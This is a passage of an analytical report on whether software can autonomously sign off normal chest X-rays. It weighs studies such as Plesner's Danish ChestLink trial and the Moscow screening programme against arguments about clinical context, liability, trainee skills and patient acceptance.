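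Software that assists radiologists has done little to reduce their workload. In the UK, 58% of departments use AI to help interpret images. Of these, 13% report a lower workload as a result and 15% a higher one. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which commercial chest X-ray software either lengthened reading times or shortened them by only a few seconds. The radiologist still has to read the film and now has to check the software too. A supporter of autonomy can reply that software saves time only on films that no radiologist opens. The College draws a different conclusion from its UK figures and asks for more training places, along with AI for administrative work such as drafting reports.

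Software could in principle take many films off radiologists' worklists. Topff and colleagues classified routine reports from two Dutch hospitals and found that 69.5% were normal at the general hospital and 50.6% at the cancer centre. Abnormalities are rarer in screening, where Vasilev and colleagues cite rates of 1% to 20%. They add that long runs of normal films may cause errors, because a radiologist who has found nothing wrong may stop looking too early.

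### The Danish study of 2023

The best-known evidence that software misses less than radiologists comes from Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. They retrospectively ran ChestLink version 2.6 on consecutive PA films of 1,529 adults, taken in January 2020 at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. The patients had a median age of 69 and came from emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics.

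Two specialist chest radiologists labelled every film without seeing the software's result, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They used four categories: critical, other remarkable, unremarkable and normal. "Unremarkable" films were abnormal but showed only minor findings. By this reference standard, 1,100 films (72%) were abnormal, including 617 with critical findings, and 429 were normal.

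The researchers also classified the reports the hospitals' radiologists had written at the time. They excluded 22 reports with insufficient text and compared the rest with the same labels. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

| | ChestLink 2.6 | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films not classed as normal | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
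| Critical films not classed as normal | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |
| Normal films classed as normal | 120 of 429 (28.0%) | about 394 of 429 (91.8%) |
| All films classed as normal | 130 | about 693 |
| Of these, abnormal | 10 (7.7%) | 299 (43%) |
| Of these, critical | 1 (0.8%) | 39 (5.6%) |

Chance does not explain the difference in sensitivity, because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. For all abnormal films, the interval is 98.3% to 99.6% for the software and 69.5% to 74.9% for the reports. For critical films, it is 99.1% to 99.9% for the software and 91.2% to 95.3% for the reports.

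ChestLink correctly classed 120 normal films, or 7.8% of all the films, and Plesner and colleagues give this figure as the potential share for autonomous reporting. The software would also have signed off 10 abnormal films, which brings the automation share to 8.5%. The false omission rate was 7.7% (confidence interval roughly 4% to 14%). This is far above the 0.5% in the Oulu study, partly because the Danish sample contained so many abnormal films.

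The software could report 11.6% of outpatient films, the highest share of any group, and 6.2% of emergency films, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. In a post quoted in Links Medicus' *Study shows potential for autonomous reporting of normal chest radiographs* (2023), the journal that published the study gave a range of 6% to 12% across referral settings, so the figure for inpatients must lie in that range. The software missed no critical or other remarkable finding among outpatients, and its sensitivity was above 96% at every hospital.

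ChestLink missed one critical film, from a 44-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath. The film showed very subtle signs of pneumonia, which a CT scan confirmed five hours later. The radiologist who originally reported the X-ray had also called it normal. Plesner told RSNA that the team could not find a film on which the software had made "a major mistake". That description is fair if an error that a radiologist also made does not count as major.

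### Why the reports did so much worse

The 27-point gap in sensitivity is the study's most striking result and the easiest to misread. Plesner and colleagues consider it "not meaningful" to compare the software's accuracy with the radiologists' because the two work at different operating points.

Radiologists accept some misses to avoid false alarms, because calling a normal film abnormal can lead to a CT scan, another appointment and weeks of worry. ChestLink can flag films much more readily, because any film it does not sign goes to a radiologist. It left 309 of the 429 normal films (72%) unsigned, and a radiologist who called the same share of normal films abnormal would also miss very little.

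Suppose a clerk picked 130 of the 1,529 films at random and reported them as normal without looking at them. About 94 of them would be abnormal, including about 52 critical ones. Yet the clerk would have a sensitivity of 91.5%, well above the 72.3% of the original reports, because the other 1,006 abnormal films would be left to a radiologist. ChestLink did far better than the clerk, with only 10 abnormal films among its 130, one of them critical. This is good evidence that the software can recognise normal films, but not that it reads films better than a radiologist.

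Other comparisons have the same problem. Vasilev and colleagues cite Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021), whose software had a sensitivity of 98% on one set of films, compared with 48% for radiologists. But the software's specificity was 38%, compared with 96% for the radiologists.

The second difficulty is that the experts and the hospital radiologists had different tasks. The experts labelled whatever they could see. A hospital radiologist answers another doctor's question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, and may see no reason to mention a worn spine or an old scar that is already known. Of the 299 abnormal films that the hospital radiologists seemed to miss, 190 (64%) showed only unremarkable findings. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the Danish hospitals did not routinely report such findings, and that the researchers therefore thought they had probably underestimated the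 reports' sensitivity.

Without the unremarkable films, the reports would have missed 109 films, and their sensitivity would have been roughly 84% to 88%, depending on how many unremarkable films the sample contained. Trivial findings therefore account for about half of the 27-point gap. A later study by the same group supports this estimate. It did not count predefined minor findings, and the reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%, though the software's mistakes were on average potentially more serious for the patient than the radiologists' (AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*).

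Leaving out trivial findings cannot explain why the reports missed 39 critical films. Some of these patients may have had a known disease that the radiologist saw no need to describe again. Excluding insufficient reports, 20 of which concerned critical films, may have removed some of these cases, but probably not all. Still, the shared miss of the 44-year-old's pneumonia shows that at least one of the 39 was not a deliberate omission.

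### What radiologists miss in ordinary practice

Published miss rates for radiologists vary enormously, because researchers count different things and look for them in different ways.

Topff and colleagues found one of the lowest rates of missed findings. They used Oxipit's ChestEye Quality to compare 25,104 chest films from two Dutch hospitals with their finished reports. The software found a possible discrepancy in 5,289 cases. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed these and considered 47 to be clinically relevant misses. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, or 0.14% of all films. The confirmed misses were 25 nodules or masses, six collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces.

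Nobody re-examined the other 19,815 films, so the true rate must be higher unless the software flagged every miss. The first reviewer also averaged only three seconds per case and had no access to earlier images. A miss counted only if it could change the patient's treatment and harm the outcome, whereas the Danish study counted abnormalities even if they did not matter to the patient.

Other studies found more. Topff and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 1% to 3% between radiologists reading an ordinary mix of films. They also cite two studies of films that radiologists had already reported as normal. Those results are easier to compare with a false omission rate. Hwang and colleagues found relevant abnormalities on 2.4% of 4,208 such films, and Kaviani and colleagues found clinically important ones on 11.3% of 2,407. These were selected films, so neither figure applies directly to a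 whole department.

The rates look worst when researchers start with patients known to have the disease or use a better test to find it. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, compared the written reports of 499 chest films with the consensus of two radiologists who also had CT scans and additional X-rays. The reports mentioned 52% of lung lesions, 78% of consolidations and 43% of areas of collapsed lung. Some of these abnormalities, and some of the lung cancers in the Leeds study, may have been invisible on the original films.

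Radiologists do miss findings, as supporters of autonomy maintain. A supporter might cite 28% from Denmark and an opponent 0.14% from the Netherlands, but most of the difference comes from what counts as a miss and who looks for it, rather than from how good the radiologists are.

### Would patients be no worse off?

The software's mistakes on the films it signs off are also better compared with those a radiologist would make on the same films than with radiologists' overall miss rate. The software replaces the radiologist only on those films, which are likely to be among the easiest.

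In the Danish sample, the software would have signed 130 reports and left 1,399 films to the radiologists, who would presumably have read them as they did before. The radiologists' original reports missed 299 abnormal films, and at most 10 of these can be among the 130, so at least 289 misses would have remained. Autonomous reporting can reduce errors on the films left to radiologists only indirectly, if they use the time it saves to read more carefully.

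The evidence from the signed films is more favourable. The radiologist had also missed the only critical finding that ChestLink missed, so letting the software sign would have added no critical misses in this sample. On the other nine abnormal films, it would have added between zero and nine less serious misses, depending on how many of the findings the radiologists had mentioned in their original reports. This is a better argument for autonomy than the 27-point gap because it compares the software and the radiologists on the same films.

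It rests on only 130 films, however, and one critical miss in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. To show that the rate of clinically relevant misses in the software's signed reports was no higher than the 0.14% that Topff and colleagues found, a hospital would need about 2,100 signed reports without such a miss, by the rule of three. At an automation share of 8.5%, that would mean running the software on about 25,000 films. Plesner and colleagues called for larger prospective studies in which radiologists still review the films that the software reports (AuntMinnie).

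Finally, Plesner and colleagues argue that the NHS takes so many chest X-rays that automating even a small percentage could free radiologists' time for more complex work. At the Danish automation share of 8.5%, software would sign about 680,000 of England's 8.0 million films. If each takes a radiologist one minute, this would save about 11,000 hours a year, or the working time of roughly seven full-time radiologists, compared with a UK shortage of 2,313. The estimate is generous in one respect, because it includes bedside films, which ChestLink cannot sign. Clinics with healthier patients could automate a larger share, but normal chest X-rays take so little time to read that automating them cannot make up for much of the shortage.

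A small saving can matter to a department with a growing backlog. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week and its radiologists can report 950. The backlog grows by 50 films a week, or 2,600 a year. If software signs off 85 of the 1,000, the radiologists receive 915 and the backlog shrinks by 35 films a week. Patients with abnormal films would also wait less, even though the software doesn't report theirs.

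## The case for keeping a radiologist on every film, and proposals in between

Opponents of autonomous reporting argue that a radiologist does more than separate normal films from abnormal ones. A radiologist also relates the film to the patient's symptoms and takes responsibility for the report, and reading many normal films helps radiologists learn the job and stay good at it. Opponents can argue this while accepting that software can recognise a normal film and that a backlog harms patients. Surveys also suggest that few patients want software to work alone, although one figure cited for this, 5%, is weaker evidence than it seems.

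### The question behind the film

A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if their chest X-ray is correctly reported as normal. A radiologist who has read the GP's request can recommend the scan in the report. Better image analysis would not remove this objection to autonomous reporting, because a program that never missed a visible abnormality still could not identify who needs further tests from the film alone.

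Supporters can reply that the GP has met the patient and can arrange a scan without a radiologist's prompting. Radiologists also do not reliably prompt GPs to do so. In the Leeds study, 146 people with lung cancer had an entirely normal report on their first X-ray, although the staff who wrote the reports could presumably read the requests. But doctors commonly order no further tests for a while after a normal report, so a GP may need the prompt most when the film is clear. Neither side offers a figure for how often radiologists recommend a CT scan after a normal film. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by sending a film to a radiologist whenever the request mentions weight loss or coughing up blood, though the software would then report fewer films on its own.

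Radiologists also use the patient's history and clinical situation to interpret what they see, and software does not. Plesner told RSNA that this was the likely reason the software's misses in the second Danish study were potentially more serious. He concluded that software must be more sensitive than a radiologist to sign normal reports without lowering the standard of care. A stricter threshold may catch faint abnormalities that a radiologist would have looked for because of the symptoms, but it does not help a smoker whose film really is normal.

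Another argument for keeping the radiologist is that people and software make different mistakes. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, human errors often come from perception, fatigue or distraction, while software tends to fail on unfamiliar data or for lack of context. These errors overlap only partly, so each reader may catch some of what the other misses. Autonomous reporting removes this protection from every film the software reports alone. Two readers can still miss the same finding, as ChestLink and the radiologist did with the 44-year-old's pneumonia, and the review warns that a badly designed collaboration can cancel the benefit.

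### Liability for a wrong report

If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the patient knows whose report was wrong, but Nash and colleagues find no established framework for assigning responsibility when AI makes the error. The instructions for commercial radiology software typically make the professional who uses it responsible for all resulting decisions. Nash and colleagues doubt that this can apply when no professional is involved in the report. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others would hold the hospital that installed the software responsible.

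Fergus Gleeson, a professor at Oxford University Hospitals, expects the law to hold the user responsible for a failed interpretation. He told the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026 that blaming the company would be like blaming a social media platform for what people post on it, which rarely succeeds in court (AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*). The American College of Radiology (ACR) likewise proposes that licensed practitioners take responsibility for the combined work of people and AI, and that this extend to "hypothetical autonomous AI systems" (*ACR Response to OSTP RFI on AI Regulatory Reforms*, a submission to the White House science office).

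The user of a signed report is hard to identify. The GP acts on it but did not choose the software and may not be able to check the film. The radiologists may have chosen the software, but none of them has seen the film. Gleeson's rule is therefore clear when software assists a radiologist but much less clear when it replaces one.

In January 2026, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists reported in *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* that some members think a degree of responsibility will always lie with the clinician, but that nobody is sure what this would mean in practice. The liability models it lists include joint liability of the manufacturer and the hospital trust, joint liability of the manufacturer and the government, and sole liability of the manufacturer when software works autonomously. The College wants a national deliberation to choose between them and to consider whether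 a court might find a doctor negligent for *not* using AI.

Supporters of autonomy can reply that lawmakers can settle the liability problem by assigning liability to someone. Making the manufacturer solely liable would also give it a financial reason to choose a cautious threshold. Until lawmakers act, the courts will have to decide who is liable, but only after a patient has been harmed and sues. Nash and colleagues expect case law to play an important part.

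### Effects on radiologists and trainees

Nash and colleagues warn that if normal films are removed, radiologists would read a higher proportion of complex or subtle cases, with more fatigue and a greater risk of error. They also worry that radiologists who rarely see normal films may lose their sense of where normal ends and become less willing to call a film normal. Trainees also need normal films to learn to recognise them confidently, which some consider harder than spotting disease.

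How much automation changes the mix of films radiologists read depends on the share it reports, and at cautious thresholds the change looks modest. In the first Danish study, ChestLink would have reduced the share of normal films among those radiologists read from 28% to 22%. In Oulu, the share without a significant finding would have fallen from about 48% to 37%. The fear that radiologists will see only abnormal films is therefore exaggerated at both sites, but it is more realistic where software signs most films, as Oxipit reports for occupational health checks in Vilnius. These percentages also don't show that the remaining normal films are the ones that were harder for the software to clear.

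Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, mixed worklists and random allocation of some normal films to radiologists. Trainees could work through teaching lists of normal films or write a second report on films the software has classed as normal. These remedies seem workable, but each uses some of the time that autonomous reporting was meant to save.

Having a radiologist read every film does not protect skills either if the software's answer is on the screen. Annemiek Snoeckx, chair of radiology at Antwerp University Hospital, described two fears at the same European congress as Gleeson. Radiologists may stop looking carefully because they trust the tool, and trainees may never learn to recognise patterns because the tool flags everything for them. She thinks AI could equally improve radiologists' skills by catching subtle disease and reducing errors from fatigue, and that the outcome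 depends on how departments introduce it and teach with it. Both fears concern software that assists a radiologist. When software signs the report itself, no radiologist reads the film, so none can defer to the software.

### What patients accept

Nash and colleagues write that 80% of respondents in a recent survey supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. They cite an American article from 2023, which predates the survey. The figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), for which the polling company J.L. Partners surveyed 1,021 adults in Great Britain in December 2024.

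Respondents chose the statement closest to their view:

| Statement | Share |
|---|---|
| The radiologist examines the scan or test, with AI as an assistant | 39% |
| AI works independently, but a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans and tests without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently, without a radiologist's input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The 80% matches the sum of the three answers that include AI. The 5% preferred full autonomy to every alternative, but others might accept it without preferring it. The question was about scans and tests in general and about detecting illness. It did not mention normal chest X-rays, or software that passes every doubtful film to a radiologist.

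When the same poll asked about AI analysing scans in real time *instead of* a human radiologist, the result was very different, with 37% comfortable and 35% uncomfortable. The public seems divided about replacing the radiologist for this task but strongly in favour of having a doctor somewhere in the process. A Health Foundation survey similarly found much more support for AI in decisions when a person checks its output.

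Patients may be more cautious than the public. In the College's poll, 32% of people with a long-term health condition were comfortable with AI in healthcare, against 41% of healthy people. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 162 outpatients who came for imaging at a London hospital network in 2023 and 2024. Half would not trust a computer to make medical decisions, 23% would, and 71% thought doctors should be responsible for decisions that involve AI. The researchers interpret this last answer as opposition to autonomous AI, but a patient could want a doctor to be responsible for the service without wanting one to read every film. On errors, 36% took the view more favourable to AI, 29% the less favourable one and 35% neither.

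Supporters of autonomy can object that these surveys don't mention what patients might gain from AI, such as a same-day report instead of one weeks later. The College thinks information would help, because 76% of people who are very familiar with AI are comfortable with it in healthcare, compared with 40% overall. The cause may run the other way, since people who like a technology tend to learn about it. Nash and colleagues would label each report as AI-generated and let patients opt out. Most respondents to an American survey, *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, wanted that option, and a large majority thought medical centres should disclose their use of AI.

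### The RSNA debate

Two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania, Saurabh Jha and Warren Gefter, debated autonomous AI at the RSNA's annual meeting on 4 December 2025. In an informal poll by the meeting's bulletin, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter, who opposed autonomy, and 31.6% with Jha (RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, February 2026). But the motion was about AI interpreting *all* chest X-rays, a much broader proposal than letting it sign only the normal ones.

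Jha argued that doctors now use chest X-rays to manage known disease and check that procedures have worked, rather than to make a diagnosis. He compared the X-ray to a white blood cell count, which pathologists don't confirm by hand each time. For films taken with a portable machine, he would have AI report only the position of lines and tubes, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated, and whether there is a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). He also argued that having radiologists check every film defeats the purpose of AI, and cited studies in which chest radiologists performed worse with its help (Klenske). Radiologists would still have work in quality control.

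Gefter called total autonomy "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". He said that AI lacked the reasoning and contextual understanding to interpret findings, especially in complex cases, and proposed that it draft reports and gather earlier images and clinical data for the radiologist. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* lists some of the mistakes Gefter showed, including a chest X-ray report that mentioned a hip prosthesis and reports that cited nonexistent earlier examinations. Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford, whom the organisers asked to judge the debate, estimates that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain such unsupported statements, known as hallucinations. In her comparison of four models, the rate ranged from 5% to 55%.

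These are faults of models that write reports. A classifier that computes an abnormality score composes no sentences and cannot invent a prosthesis, though it can still miss a tumour. The other arguments apply to normal classifiers to different degrees:

| Argument | Bearing on software that signs only normal films |
|---|---|
| Models write very different reports on the same film (Hong) | Slight, though two products may still sign different films |
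| AI lacks the clinical context (Gefter) | Strong for patients with worrying symptoms |
| No reliable method detects a decline in performance as it happens (Gefter) | Strong, because no radiologist reads the signed films |
| AI cannot take legal responsibility (Hong) | Strong |
| The chest X-ray is only a data point (Jha) | Weak for films that GPs request |
| Checking every film removes the gain in efficiency (Jha) | Strong |

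Jha's comparison with a blood count works best for patients in intensive care, who may have a film every day to check a tube. Most of those films are taken at the bedside, and ChestLink cannot report bedside films autonomously. It can report the sort of film a GP's patient has for a cough, but that film is a diagnostic test. Jha's main argument therefore supports a different kind of automation from the one Oxipit sells.

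Imperfect drafts from report-writing models do not by themselves show that the models perform worse than radiologists. Hong cited a study in which radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 generated reports without changes. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and only 73.3% of radiologists' reports, and judged that findings were missing from 18.5% and 17.8% respectively.

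Gefter also conceded more than the poll suggests. He said that AI does well at narrow tasks such as identifying films that are normal or show no actionable disease, and that it was already being used autonomously for such tasks. He would let AI read the films on which it is highly certain and pass the others to a radiologist. ChestLink works very similarly, so he and Oxipit may differ mainly about how much evidence and monitoring a hospital needs before using AI autonomously.

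### Where professional bodies stand

In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to delay creating regulatory pathways for autonomous AI. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that the request explicitly covered software that identifies normal examinations, and that the two organizations argued there were no research-based criteria for showing that it would work at different hospitals. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists' *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) advocated keeping a human in the loop.

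The Royal College of Radiologists' January 2026 position describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" but accepts that it could play a greater role in time. The College wants regulators to require more evidence as a task's autonomy and potential effect on patients increase. A month later, the Society of Radiographers' *The AI healthcare 'revolution' must be led by expert clinicians* (2026) announced the College's joint statement with other professions against replacing clinical expertise. The two positions are compatible only if software can sign a report without replacing expertise, for example because radiologists still set the rules and check the results.

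### Proposals in between

The most cautious proposal is to have software sort the films and radiologists still read all of them. RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Shows Potential for Triaging Chest X-rays* (2019) describes an early system that moved films with critical findings to the front of the queue. Software that recognises normal films can instead move them to the back, and Oxipit's low-priority queue for ChestLink's reports works this way. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents its silent trial as a test of triage.

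Sorting gets abnormal films read sooner and still gives every film a radiologist's report, but it saves no reading time, which matters a great deal in a department that cannot keep up. A hospital that receives 1,000 films a week and can report 950, for example, falls behind by 50 a week. If software sends 85 likely normal films to the back of the queue each week, the radiologists read the other 915 first and have time for only 35 of the 85. After a year, 2,600 likely normal films are waiting. A film that joins the end of that queue will wait about 74 weeks, so the radiologist's eventual reading offers little protection to a patient whose tumour the software missed.

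A second approach restricts autonomous reporting to settings with many healthy people. Plesner's group found ChestLink most useful for outpatients, and Oxipit recommends it for primary care and large screening projects, such as those for tuberculosis. Gefter accepts its use for tuberculosis screening in poor countries with many cases, where he thinks the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. This approach benefits from a lower false omission rate when disease is rare. But a missed finding may go undetected for longer in an outpatient, because a GP's patient goes home and may not return for weeks, while an inpatient is under observation and may soon have another film or a CT scan. Using autonomous reporting to screen healthy job applicants is therefore a different proposal from using it to investigate a smoker's cough, even though both involve outpatients.

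Nash and colleagues would let the software sign normal reports but allow the referring doctor to request a radiologist's reading. This helps when the patient is a smoker who has lost weight, because the GP has a reason to doubt a normal report. It is less useful when the software misses a small tumour in someone with mild symptoms, since nothing prompts the GP to request a second reading.

They would also have radiologists report a random selection of the films that the software classed as normal. If the sample were large enough, it would reveal errors that no referring doctor suspects. It would also give radiologists and trainees some normal films to read. Sampling would protect future patients better than present ones, because radiologists would not read most of the films the software signs off. Maclean and colleagues call this kind of supervision "human on the loop", meaning that people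 monitor the system continuously but do not take part in each decision. Jha's idea of radiologists as quality controllers is similar. Neither version would be lawful in the UK without a change to the radiation regulations.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish. They could measure how often autonomous reports are wrong compared with radiologists' reports on the same films, and how badly the errors harm patients. They could also study how often a radiologist's knowledge of the patient's history changes what happens after a normal film, whether reading fewer normal films makes radiologists less accurate, and how quickly a hospital would notice that its software had deteriorated.

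Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the answers. Faster reports for many patients might mean a few more missed findings, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable, particularly because the patients who gain are not the ones who are harmed. They can also disagree about whether a named professional must answer for each report or an institution can answer for all of them. Better results could persuade Gefter, who objects mainly to the accuracy and reliability of current systems, but might not persuade a patient who wants a doctor to have looked at the film.

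## How many chest X-rays could be reported without a radiologist

Estimates of the share of chest X-rays that could be reported without a radiologist range from 8.5% to 71.5%. The lowest comes from Danish hospitals, where 72% of X-rays were abnormal, and the highest from visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, whose X-rays were abnormal in 1.5% of cases. Much of the range is due to differences in patients' health, but the studies also differ in software, thresholds and definitions. Some published percentages measure something other than this share.

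Four of the studies in the table below have not appeared earlier in this report. Dyer, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays*, tested version 2.2 of red dot, a product of their employer Behold.ai, on 4,060 films from nine NHS hospital sites. Siemens Healthineers tested its AI NAD ("no actionable disease") Analyzer on films from more than 14,000 patients of an American outpatient company, according to Radiology Business' *AI shows potential to reduce radiologists’ chest X-ray workload*. Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, ran three programs on films from check-ups in Moscow. Subramanian, Jaikumar and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays*, describe a system that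 the company 5C Network uses in India.

The figures for Blake's study in East Kent, Yoo's simulation of Korean health screening, Sridharan's study in Singapore and AlJasmi's study of visa applicants come from Vasilev and colleagues' January 2026 review. The reviewers calculated many of the underlying counts themselves, so these rows are less certain than the others. A dash means the review does not name the software. The automation share includes films the software would have reported wrongly.

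| Study | Year | Software | Setting | Abnormal films | Normal films signed | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 2023 | ChestLink 2.6 | Danish hospitals | 72% | 28% | 8.5% |
| Dyer and colleagues | 2021 | – | British emergency, GP and outpatient films | about 41% | 24.9% | 15.0% |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | 2022 | ChestLink | Finnish primary care | 52% | 36.4% | 17.8% |
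| Dyer and colleagues | 2022 | red dot 2.2 | Nine English hospital sites | 56% | 40% | 18.5% |
| Schalekamp and colleagues | 2024 | Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 (3.1.4.4), strict threshold | Two Dutch hospitals | 71% | 53% | 18.8% |
| Siemens study in Radiology Business | Films from 2020–22 | AI NAD Analyzer | American outpatients | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Sridharan and colleagues | 2024 | Lunit INSIGHT CXR | Singapore general hospital | 61% | 69% | 28.6% |
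| Blake and colleagues | 2023 | – | English hospital trust, all departments | 50% | 79% | 39.3% |
| Yoo and colleagues | 2022 | – | Korean health screening | 11% | 48% | 42.9% |
| Vasilev and colleagues | 2025 | Three Russian programs | Moscow check-ups | Unclear | Unclear | 54.8% |
| AlJasmi and colleagues | 2024 | qXR | Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 72.5% | 71.5% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 2025 | 5C Network's system | 17 Indian healthcare systems | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

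### Why the estimates differ

Three quantities determine the automation share:

automation share = share of films that are normal × specificity + share that are abnormal × (1 − sensitivity)

In Denmark, 28% of the films were normal, and the software would have reported 28% of those without a radiologist, or 7.8% of all films. The abnormal films it would have reported as normal add another 0.7%. In the visa screening, 98.5% of films were normal, and the software would have reported 72.5% of those, or 71.4% of all films. The abnormal films it would have reported as normal add less than 0.1%.

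The share of films that are normal limits how many software can sign. Perfect software could have signed 28% of the Danish films and 87.7% of those on which Kumar and colleagues tested qXR at an English hospital trust. But this limit explains only part of the difference in automation share. If the visa software had signed 28% of normal films, as ChestLink did in Denmark, its automation share would have been about 28%, well below 71.5%. If ChestLink had signed 72.5% of the Danish normal films, its share would have been about 21%.

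In the 2022 study by Dyer and colleagues, older patients had a smaller share of normal films, and red dot signed a much smaller proportion of those normal films. Among patients aged 18 to 30, 79% of films were normal and the software signed 50.7% of all films. For patients in their seventies, the figures were 31% and 3.4%, and the software signed none of the films of patients over 90. It signed about 63% of the normal films in the youngest group and about 11% of those from patients in their seventies. A hospital with many elderly patients would therefore have fewer films signed by the software than its share of normal films suggests.

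The same software can also sign off very different shares of films at different hospitals. Red dot signed off between 3.5% and 30.6% of films at the nine English sites. Most of this variation matched differences in the share of normal films, which ranged from 15% to 75%, but at one site the software signed off only 3.9% although 42% of films were normal. That site supplied just 102 films, so the low rate could be due to chance or local equipment. Keski-Filppula and colleagues report that in Oxipit's own tests of ChestLink on about a million films, the software signed off between 10% and 55% of the normal ones, depending on the dataset.

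A looser confidence threshold increases the share of films that software can report without a radiologist. Lunit's software reported 18.8% of the Dutch films as normal at the strict setting and 45.1% at the default one, where it missed more findings. The same trade-off probably explains the Singapore result. The software there reported 28.6% of films as normal, more than in any other hospital study in the table except Blake's, but 299 of those 5,989 films were abnormal, a false omission rate of 5%. In East Kent, only 3 of the 390 films reported as normal were abnormal, although the software correctly identified 79% of the normal films. This is the most favourable result from an ordinary hospital population, and if it held elsewhere, estimates of 15% to 20% would be too low. But with only 390 films, the true false omission rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.2%.

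Siemens took the opposite approach. About 71% of its outpatients had no actionable disease, but the software identified only 29% of their films, or 2,891. It missed actionable disease in 0.3% of all cases, significant findings in 0.06%, and no critical findings. A company that tolerated more misses could have reported a much larger share of films from the same patients. The Siemens researchers also defined "no actionable disease" on the assumption that a radiologist would still review every film, perhaps with a shorter procedure for the 21% of all films that the software identified.

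The definition of "normal" affects the middle columns of the table more directly than the last one. Schalekamp and colleagues counted 479 films as strictly normal and another 332 as having only clinically irrelevant findings, such as a medical device or wear in the spine. The software signed 254 of the first group and 45 of the second, which is 53% of normal films under the strict definition and 37% if films with irrelevant findings also count as normal. The automation share is 18.8% under both definitions because the software signed the same 314 films in total. The definition affects that share only when developers use it to train the software or set its threshold. Software that must flag every healed rib fracture will leave more films to the radiologist than software that looks for disease requiring treatment.

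Most researchers leave out films that the software cannot report without a radiologist, such as bedside and children's films. Counting those films lowers the Dutch share from 18.8% to 15.1%. The English study of red dot included front-to-back (AP) films and poor-quality films, and the software reported 3.6% of the AP films without a radiologist, compared with 20.9% of the PA films. The study's 18.5% share still does not predict the share for the NHS, because Dyer and colleagues chose films to cover a variety of patients and equipment rather than taking them consecutively.

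In a general hospital with many old and ill patients, the best-supported range for the share of chest X-rays that software could report without a radiologist is 8% to 20%. Primary care and outpatient clinics might reach about 20%. Shares above 40% come almost entirely from screening, where few films need a radiologist. In Korea, 89% of films were normal, and the software reported fewer than half of those on its own, which was 43% of all films.

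### The Moscow programme and its missing false alarms

The Moscow programme is the largest prospective test of autonomous reporting. Between May and September 2024, the team ran three software programs on 575,549 films from adults attending preventive examinations. The films were either standard chest X-rays or fluorograms, a type of chest X-ray that Russia uses for mass screening. In *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025) identify the programs as Celsus, Third Opinion and a product from FtizisBioMed. The team set all three to a sensitivity of 100% and treated specificity as unimportant.

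The programs sorted films into "normal" and "not normal". The second category included disease, the after-effects of old illnesses and operations, congenital features and changes due to age. Radiologists still reported the films, as Russian law required.

The programs classed 315,491 films (54.8%) as normal. Expert checks found abnormalities on 411 of these, and the team considered 290 of them clinically significant. The published error rate of 0.05% is 290 divided by all 575,549 films. As a share of the films classed as normal, the rate is 0.09%, or 0.13% if all 411 misses count. Both figures are far below the false omission rate of 0.5% in Oulu. Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results*, write that staged expert reviews found the misses. If experts did not examine every film classed as normal, the true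 number of misses could be higher than 411.

More surprisingly, the review lists no false positives for the programme, which gives a specificity of 100%. For that to be correct, three software programs tuned never to miss anything would have had to examine more than half a million films without flagging a single normal one.

The zero arises because the review treats every flagged film as a true positive. Subtracting the 315,491 films classed as normal from the total leaves 260,058, exactly the number the review lists as true positives. The review also counts the 121 minor misses as true negatives, so they don't appear as errors.

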